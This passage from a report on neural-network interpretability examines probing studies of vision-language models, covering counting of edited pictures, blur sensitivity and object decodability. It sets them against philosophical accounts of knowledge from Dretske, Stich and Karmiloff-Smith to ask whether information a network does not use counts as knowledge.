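Another way to answer the objection is to train the probe only on what the model can already do. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this in three models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and LLaVA-v1.6 with 7 billion. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and a version edited to change a familiar number. In one pair, the ostrich has two legs in the ordinary picture and three in the edited one, and the model is asked how many legs the animal has. The smaller Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

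Zhou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe at every layer of the language model to predict a count from 1 to 9. Each probe read the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. They trained the probes only on photographs from a separate counting dataset that the model had counted correctly, 19,753 for the smaller Qwen model. The training images did not include a three-legged ostrich.

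When the Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer had often given the true count a probability above one half, before later layers shifted towards the familiar number. This happened in 49.8% of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. Zhou and colleagues counted only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. But because success at any one of several layers was enough, these figures need a baseline, as with Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers. A useful one would be how often a probe gave a probability above one half to a count that was neither true nor familiar.

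They then asked where in the network this information begins to govern the answer. For each pair, they measured how far the edit moved the model's score for the true count minus its score for the familiar one, and how far it moved the same difference in the probe's scores. In layers 12 to 23 of the smaller Qwen model, pairs whose probe difference moved one standard deviation further had a model difference that moved only 0.12 further. In layers 24 to 35, the last twelve, the figure was 0.88. The association became consistently positive 71% of the way through this model's layers, 59% of the way through the larger Qwen model's and 77% of the way through LLaVA's.

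These are correlations, so Zhou and colleagues also ran an interchange test, though only in the smaller Qwen model. They gave the model the ordinary picture and replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the corresponding activation from its run on the edited picture.

| Layer after which they replaced the token | Average change in t | Share of the edit's full effect |
|---|---|---|
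| 26 | 0.067 | 22% |
| 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| 35 (the last) | 0.301 | 100% |

After the last layer, only this token determines the answer, so replacing it there reproduces the full effect of the edit. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the late states change the answer and the earlier ones do not, which is right for the last prompt token. But replacing that token's state at layer 20 leaves all the picture's tokens as they were for the two-legged ostrich, and attention at layer 27 can still bring in information from them. The picture's tokens may have carried the influential information about the legs through all the middle layers. The test therefore shows where this information reaches the last prompt token, but doesn't rule out that the model used it earlier.

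If only the true and familiar counts are compared, the full effect, a change of 0.301 in t, multiplies the odds of the true count by e^0.301, or about 1.35. The edit therefore makes the true count slightly more likely on average, but the model usually still gives the familiar number. In this report's terms, the count is outweighed information, though the effect may be close to zero for some individual pairs.

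A model may also form information about an object too late for the processing that would have used it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that to answer a factual question about a pictured object, a model must first form a representation of the object and then recall facts associated with it. As their title suggests, a model may complete the first step too late for the second. Such a model could use information about the object to name it but not to answer a question about its history.

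### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also used twelve sets of benchmark questions to test how much the three models' answers depend on visual detail. They blurred each picture in seven steps until no outlines remained, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers were unchanged in the smaller Qwen model, 28.7% in the larger one and 48.1% in LLaVA.

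RePOPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. About half of the answers stayed the same when the pictures were blurred. At the strongest blur, 93.3% of these answers were correct, while accuracy on all the questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the blur results that a model can be marked correct without responding to the detail a question is meant to test.

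But a model that uses the picture perfectly could produce similar figures. Suppose that 500 pictures contain a spoon and 500 do not, and that a model answers "yes" whenever it detects a spoon and "no" otherwise. It gets every clear picture right. Under heavy blur it detects no spoons and always answers "no", so half of its answers are unchanged, all the unchanged ones are correct, and its accuracy is 50%. Blurring a picture without a spoon should not change the answer, so adding a spoon to it would be a better test.

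Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured sensitivity more finely, in six models. An object detector located the region that the question was about, and Zhang blurred only that region. If p is the model's distribution over the next word for the clear picture and p′ its distribution for the blurred one, the sensitivity score is

VSI = D_KL(p ‖ p′).

A score of 0 means that blurring changed nothing, and Zhang called a case insensitive if its score was below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive, depending on the model and on which of three benchmarks Zhang used. Zhang also blurred the whole picture in a test of 200 cases with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, and only 6% of those cases were insensitive. The models' outputs thus usually depended on the picture, though often not on the chosen region. One of the benchmarks, POPE, includes questions about absent objects, for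 which there is no correct region to blur.

To test whether the encoders represented the blurring, Zhang trained linear probes on all six models' encoders to tell blurred from clear versions of 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to it.

| Measure, across the six models | Insensitive pictures | Sensitive control pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at detecting blur | 72–79% | 86–91% |
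| Least information about blur implied by the average accuracy | 0.19 bits | 0.49 bits |

On the insensitive pictures, blurring changed the model's most likely next word in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder carries the information but the language model fails to pass it on, and calls this a failure of routing rather than representation.

The figures do not establish that. The probes detected blur, and an encoder could register that a region is blurred without encoding which object it contains. The model might also recognise the object both with and without the blur, and then its answer should stay the same. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed words from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of at least 0.65 in every model, but chance accuracy on a two-way test is 50%, so a probe performing at chance would still have produced gaps of 0.39 to 0.48.

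The second row of the table gives the least information implied by each probe accuracy a, which is 1 − H(a), where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. By this measure, the probes recovered less than half as much information from the insensitive pictures as from the controls. Part of the insensitivity may therefore arise because blurring changed the encoder's output less for these pictures than for the controls.

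The encoders carried some information about the blur, but it rarely changed the answer. When the answer was stable, they carried less of this information or carried it in a less accessible form. No probe tested for information about the object, so it is unclear whether that information was missing or just unused. Different models tended to give stable answers on the same pictures (the average rank correlation was 0.40), which could reflect a shared weakness or questions whose answers should not change.

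### Object information that disappears and returns

Training an encoder as part of a vision-language model can change how well a linear probe reads objects from it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, compared three encoders before and after this training. They trained linear probes to name the object in greyscale pictures, using 708 kinds of object with up to five pictures of each, and tested the probes on held-out pictures. The probes read the average of each picture's tokens. The table gives their accuracy at the best layer.

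| Model | Encoder before joint training | Encoder after joint training | Picture tokens in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

Joint training changed little in PaliGemma. In the other two models, it made the object much harder to decode from the encoder, but the object was easy to decode again from the language model. In mPLUG-Owl, decoding had mostly recovered by the output of the connecting module, before the language model.

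The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so by the data processing inequality, information missing from the encoder could not have reappeared later. Chen and colleagues also ran blank pictures through the models and found that the probes then did little better than always guessing the most common label. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that decoding can overstate how much a model relies on the picture unless researchers also run a check like this one, with the image removed.

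Chen and colleagues conclude that joint training had probably reformatted the object information, not removed it. In these models, the encoder was trained together with a connecting module that contains nonlinear steps, so training could produce a format that a linear probe reads badly. Averaging the patches may make the information even harder to read, because informative differences between them can cancel out. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) similarly warns that weak results from its own probes, which used averaged tokens from 14 encoders, do not necessarily mean that information is absent.

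Even the 7.0% for mPLUG-Owl is about fifty times the 0.14% expected from guessing among 708 objects, so a linear probe could still decode the object, but poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked mPLUG-Owl what the greyscale pictures showed, it gave an acceptable name for 57.1% of the objects. The model was therefore using object information from its encoder, even though a linear probe found very little there.

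## Whether unused information can count as knowledge

A system can represent an object without knowing that it is there. So when a probe names the object from one layer's activations, it does not follow that the layer or the network knows what the object is, although a person who can name the object in a picture usually does. Even Dretske, whose theory of knowledge rests on information, required much more for knowledge than a probe can show.

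### Belief caused by information

*Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Jaeger (2004) states the view as a strict equivalence: a person knows that s is F if and only if the person believes that s is F and the information that s is F causes or sustains that belief. (Sustaining covers people who already held the belief before the information reached them.)

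Dretske's definition doesn't require reasons or justification, partly because he wanted to allow that a frog, a rat or a dog can know things. Theories that do require justification would be even harder for a network to satisfy.

The definition requires a belief, and information alone does not supply one. Suppose you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. According to Dretske, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28 people, but you don't believe there are 28, because you had no time to count. A good enough decoder might read the number from your visual system's activity, even though you could only guess it.

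For Dretske, a belief is an internal state of a kind that acquired, during learning, the function of carrying certain information. A belief can be false, as when a child who has learned what birds are sees an aeroplane and says "bird". He also holds that beliefs help determine what we do. The fruit unit h1 in the original two-unit network does not influence what the network does.

The definition also requires that the information cause the belief. Dretske gives the example of a friend who has agreed to signal his arrival with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If this pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know that he has. If you would have believed it after any knock, and someone else could have been at the door, you don't know it, even though the knocks carried the information and your belief is true.

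The two-unit network is in much the same position when it is shown an apple in an orchard. We can assume for the sake of argument that its answer "apple" expresses a belief. The answer is correct, and h1 makes it certain that the fruit is an apple, but the network answers "apple" because of the orchard and would have given the same answer for a pear. It therefore does not know that the fruit is an apple, even though a probe can identify the fruit perfectly.

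Dretske suggests a similar test for what a learner has learned. All water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water has responded only to samples that contain oxygen. To check that the child hasn't learned to recognise oxygen instead, we can present rust or air. Showing the fruit network a pear in an orchard is the same kind of test, and the network fails it. The second network, which computes 3·h1 + 2·h2, passes because its answer matches the fruit against either background. Intervening on h1 also changes that network's answer, so the tests researchers use to establish that a network uses information also check the causal part of Dretske's definition, but they don't establish that the network has beliefs.

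### Used information that nobody believes

Information can influence a person's judgement without the person believing it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When Julesz moved a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the copies, but the viewers could not say why some dots looked closer.

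In another of Stich's examples, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men regularly found the retouched photograph more attractive, but couldn't explain why and generally couldn't identify any difference.

By the use criterion, the men's visual systems represented the size of the pupils, since this information affected their judgement. Stich also accepts that such states represent things, but gives two reasons for denying that they are beliefs. First, people can normally report what they believe when asked. Second, beliefs combine freely with other beliefs. A man who believed that the pupils in one photograph were larger, and that the earlobes were larger too, could conclude that several features were larger. One of Hess's subjects who noticed only the earlobes would be unlikely to draw that conclusion, because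 the information about the pupils was cut off from the rest of what he believed.

If knowledge requires belief in this sense, even information that a network uses may not count as knowledge. Reporting and conscious access are difficult to test in a network, but we can check how widely it uses a piece of information. An ordinary image classifier can use information about an apple only to raise or lower the scores on a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model that knows a picture shows a basenji should be able to use this to name the breed, give its adult size and pick out another basenji. A model that can name an object but represents it too late in processing to recall facts about it would show the kind of isolation that Stich describes.

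Stich's main opponent, the philosopher Gilbert Harman, had a much more permissive view of belief. He argued that perception involves inference all the way from the stimulation of the retina, so there is some reason to say that a person believes even those stimulations. Stich replies that we could instead accept that inference can involve states other than beliefs. Harman's reason for calling the stimulations beliefs was that the perceiver uses them in inference as one uses beliefs, so his view does not support the claim that a network believes information it never uses.

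### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith drew a related distinction in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). What a trained network has learned can be knowledge "in the system" without yet being knowledge "to the system", as Dennett quotes them in *Learning & Labeling* (1993). Dennett compares this to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest for good evolutionary reasons but has no idea why it does so.

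Karmiloff-Smith based the distinction on her studies of children. *Beyond modularity* describes a process in which information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, imagines a girl called Paloma who learns to draw a person fluently, but only by running through the whole procedure. Later, when someone asks her to draw a man that doesn't exist, she can leave out a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the child has redescribed the information in the procedure in a form whose parts she can change separately. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, quotes Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's view that learning in a network ends where this further development in a child begins.

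Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wrote about skills stored in a network's connections, whereas a probe reads the activations for a particular picture. Still, what they call knowledge in the system already produces behavior. Paloma's early procedure lets her draw people, and the cuckoo's wiring leads it to clear the nest. A unit with a readout weight of zero contributes nothing to the output, so the information it carries doesn't qualify even as their lower grade of knowledge.

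Abrahamsen doubts that children need new representations. Paloma might keep her old ones and acquire new processes that use them more flexibly. This helps defenders of the informational criterion, because it implies that information can become available to a system without changing format. In the two-unit network, changing one readout weight would make the information available in this way.

However, Paloma develops the new process herself, while a researcher has to change the network. McClelland notices the same difference in more recent work by Andrew Lampinen, who trained a network to turn a strategy for winning a game into a strategy for losing it. The network could then do this for games where it had not practised the change. McClelland regards this as progress towards making a network's knowledge available for manipulation, but points out that Lampinen, not the network, carried out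 the constructive process that Karmiloff-Smith attributed to the learner.

### The argument from idle knowledge

The best argument for counting unused information as knowledge is that people know many things they aren't using. A woman who is thinking about dinner still knows her mother's maiden name, even if she hasn't used it in months. So a network that doesn't use its information about an object during one task might still know what the object is.

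This argument defeats any test of knowledge based on only one task, but it also depends on what happens when the task changes. The woman can give the name as soon as someone asks for it. Stich says the question brings to mind a belief she has had all along, whereas asking one of Hess's subjects about the pupils may lead the subject to form a new belief.

A frozen image classifier accepts only pictures and always scores the same categories, so we can't ask it a new question. If the readout weight on h1 is zero, no picture will make h1 affect the scores. A researcher has to train a new readout, and the training labels add information the network lacked about which differences in its activations correspond to which names. Kirichenko and colleagues' digit-only network could tell coats from dresses once it had a new last layer, but it would be strange to say that the network had known about coats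 all along.

Stich allows that a temporarily paralysed person, who can't answer any question, still has beliefs. A defender might argue that the classifier likewise has knowledge it can't express. But the paralysed person's beliefs can still affect what they think. If they hear that it is raining, they can work out that the washing on the line is getting wet. Information that has no effect on later processing can't contribute to any similar inference.

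A better test of idle knowledge is whether some input could get the system to use the information without changing its weights. The Waterbirds classifier passes this test for birds, since it usually recognises them against a grey background even when other backgrounds mislead it. We can test a vision-language model in more ways, because we can also ask it different questions about the same picture. Without further training, several such models answered more accurately when Liu and colleagues masked the picture to highlight the relevant part. A person may likewise need a hint to remember something.

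Some failures of vision-language models don't fit this description. Fu and colleagues could read the information from the encoder, but even training extra input vectors hardly helped the models use it. We therefore need evidence that a suitable question or hint would get a model to use decodable information before we treat that information as idle knowledge.

### A second output head and fine-tuning

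Some networks have more than one output head, each with its own readout weights and its own answer. Suppose the fruit network was trained with two heads. The first computes 2·h2 and the second computes 3·h1. When the picture shows an apple in a kitchen, the first head gives −2 and answers "pear", while the second gives +3 and answers "apple". The network as a whole uses the fruit information, even though its first head ignores it. A researcher who examined only the first head would make the mistake described in the argument from idle knowledge.

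If a researcher adds the second head after training, the enlarged network uses the fruit information from then on, but this does not show that the original network used it. The same is true of fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further, usually on a new task. Abrahamsen had considered a similar system that copies one of its networks and adapts the copy to a new problem while keeping the original for its old purpose. She struggled to think of two tasks for which this would clearly help. Kirichenko and colleagues later found that ImageNet and Waterbirds are one such pair.

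Later training doesn't change what the earlier network knew. This is easier to see with a copy. If we fine-tune the copy until it uses the fruit information, the original still has a weight of zero on h1 and still gets every apple in a kitchen wrong. The copy's success is evidence that the original held the information in a usable format, but it can't make the original know something.

Fine-tuning might still reveal knowledge if the network can do more afterwards than the fine-tuning taught it. Suppose we train a vision-language model on pictures of ten dog breeds, and it becomes much better at naming breeds that weren't in those pictures. The training can't have taught it those other breeds one by one, so it probably gave the model access to connections it already had between pictures and names. A new linear readout with separate weights for each breed couldn't improve on new breeds, because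 pictures of ten breeds do not determine the weights for an eleventh.

### Covert recognition of faces

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, but some show signs of recognition in indirect tests. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues describe a patient, PH, who could not recognise the faces of people he knew but responded to faces normally in such tests. Some tests measured priming, in which one item affects a person's response to a related item, and others measured interference from an item the person was supposed to ignore.

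One explanation is that the visual system still recognises the face but has lost its connection to other parts of the brain. PH would then resemble a network with a good layer and a poor readout. Burton and colleagues built a working version of an earlier model of face recognition and altered one set of its connections. The altered model behaved like PH in the priming and interference tasks.

In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property of a lesioned neural network*, Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) tested a different explanation by damaging the visual processing parts of a simple neural network model of face recognition. The damaged network still showed covert recognition in three qualitatively different tasks. This result challenges the view that covert recognition comes from an intact visual system without access to the rest of the brain. A damaged system may retain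 enough information to pass an indirect test but not enough to recognise the face openly.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that naming a face requires 10 units of evidence, and that damage has reduced what the face provides from 12 to 4, so the patient can't name it. Suppose also that another task requires 10 units, and that a printed name provides 7 of them. The matching face raises the total to 11, which is enough, while an unfamiliar face adds nothing. The damaged information affects the second task even though it can never produce a name alone.

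Since both models produce covert recognition, we cannot infer from this behaviour alone whether the visual system is intact. A similar difficulty arises when a probe does better than a network's own answer. The information may be intact but disconnected from the answer, or degraded and sufficient only for the probe's easier task. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by giving the network and the probe the same choices and measuring how much information remains in the layer.

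In covert recognition, information about a face changes how the patient responds, so this is not an example of unused information that counts as knowledge. It is also doubtful that the patient knows whose face it is, because he has no belief about this that he could report or reason from. In that respect he resembles the men in Hess's experiment. These patients show why researchers should try several tests before concluding that a network ignores some information. Information that later processing cannot reach would fail the indirect tests too.

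### Four cases compared

The criteria disagree most clearly when information can be decoded but has no influence, or the reverse. The table applies them to colour in a network with random weights, to a bird outweighed by its background, and to two kinds of token in Huang and Chang's counting network. Unless noted otherwise, information meets the usability criterion if a linear probe can read it. The last column assumes that knowledge requires a true belief caused by the information and, for the sake of argument, that a network's answer can express a belief.

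| Case | Informational criterion | Usability criterion | Use criterion | Does it give the network knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in an untrained layer | Met | Met | Met only if any effect on the output counts; not met if the effect must serve a task | No, because the network has learned nothing |
| A bird outweighed by its background | Met | Met | Met | Not in pictures where the answer is wrong |
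| The count in an object token at the end of the last layer | Met | Met for a linear probe, but not for the network's remaining processing | Not met | No, because it causes no answer |
| The count in an object token in a middle layer | Met, but weakly | Barely met for a linear probe; met for the later layers | Met | Possibly, as part of what causes a correct answer |

On Shea's account, training could later give the untrained layer's states content, and they might then support knowledge.

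The clearest case of representation without knowledge is when information about the background outweighs information about the bird. The network still uses the information about the bird, so even the strictest of the three criteria counts the bird as represented. But when the network classifies a waterbird as a landbird, it does not know that the picture shows a waterbird, because its answer is false. If it classifies the same bird correctly on a grey background, it is a better candidate for knowing what that picture shows.

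Ranking candidates for knowledge by probe accuracy can be misleading. Probes do well on the final object tokens, which can no longer affect the answer, and poorly on the middle-layer tokens, which may have contributed to the network's correct answers without being enough to produce them.

The layer itself does not know anything in any of these cases. Dretske says that when a child learns what a bird is, something in the child's head comes to respond to birds, but the child is the one who knows there is a bird in the garden. A layer likewise passes on activations that may help to cause an answer, but it has no answer of its own. If a researcher cut a network off after one layer and attached a readout, the candidate for knowledge would be the new system, including the readout. Huang and Chang's full network counted the shapes correctly in every test image, so if anything there knew how many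 shapes there were, it was the network. Even calling this knowledge is generous, because the network could only report the number.
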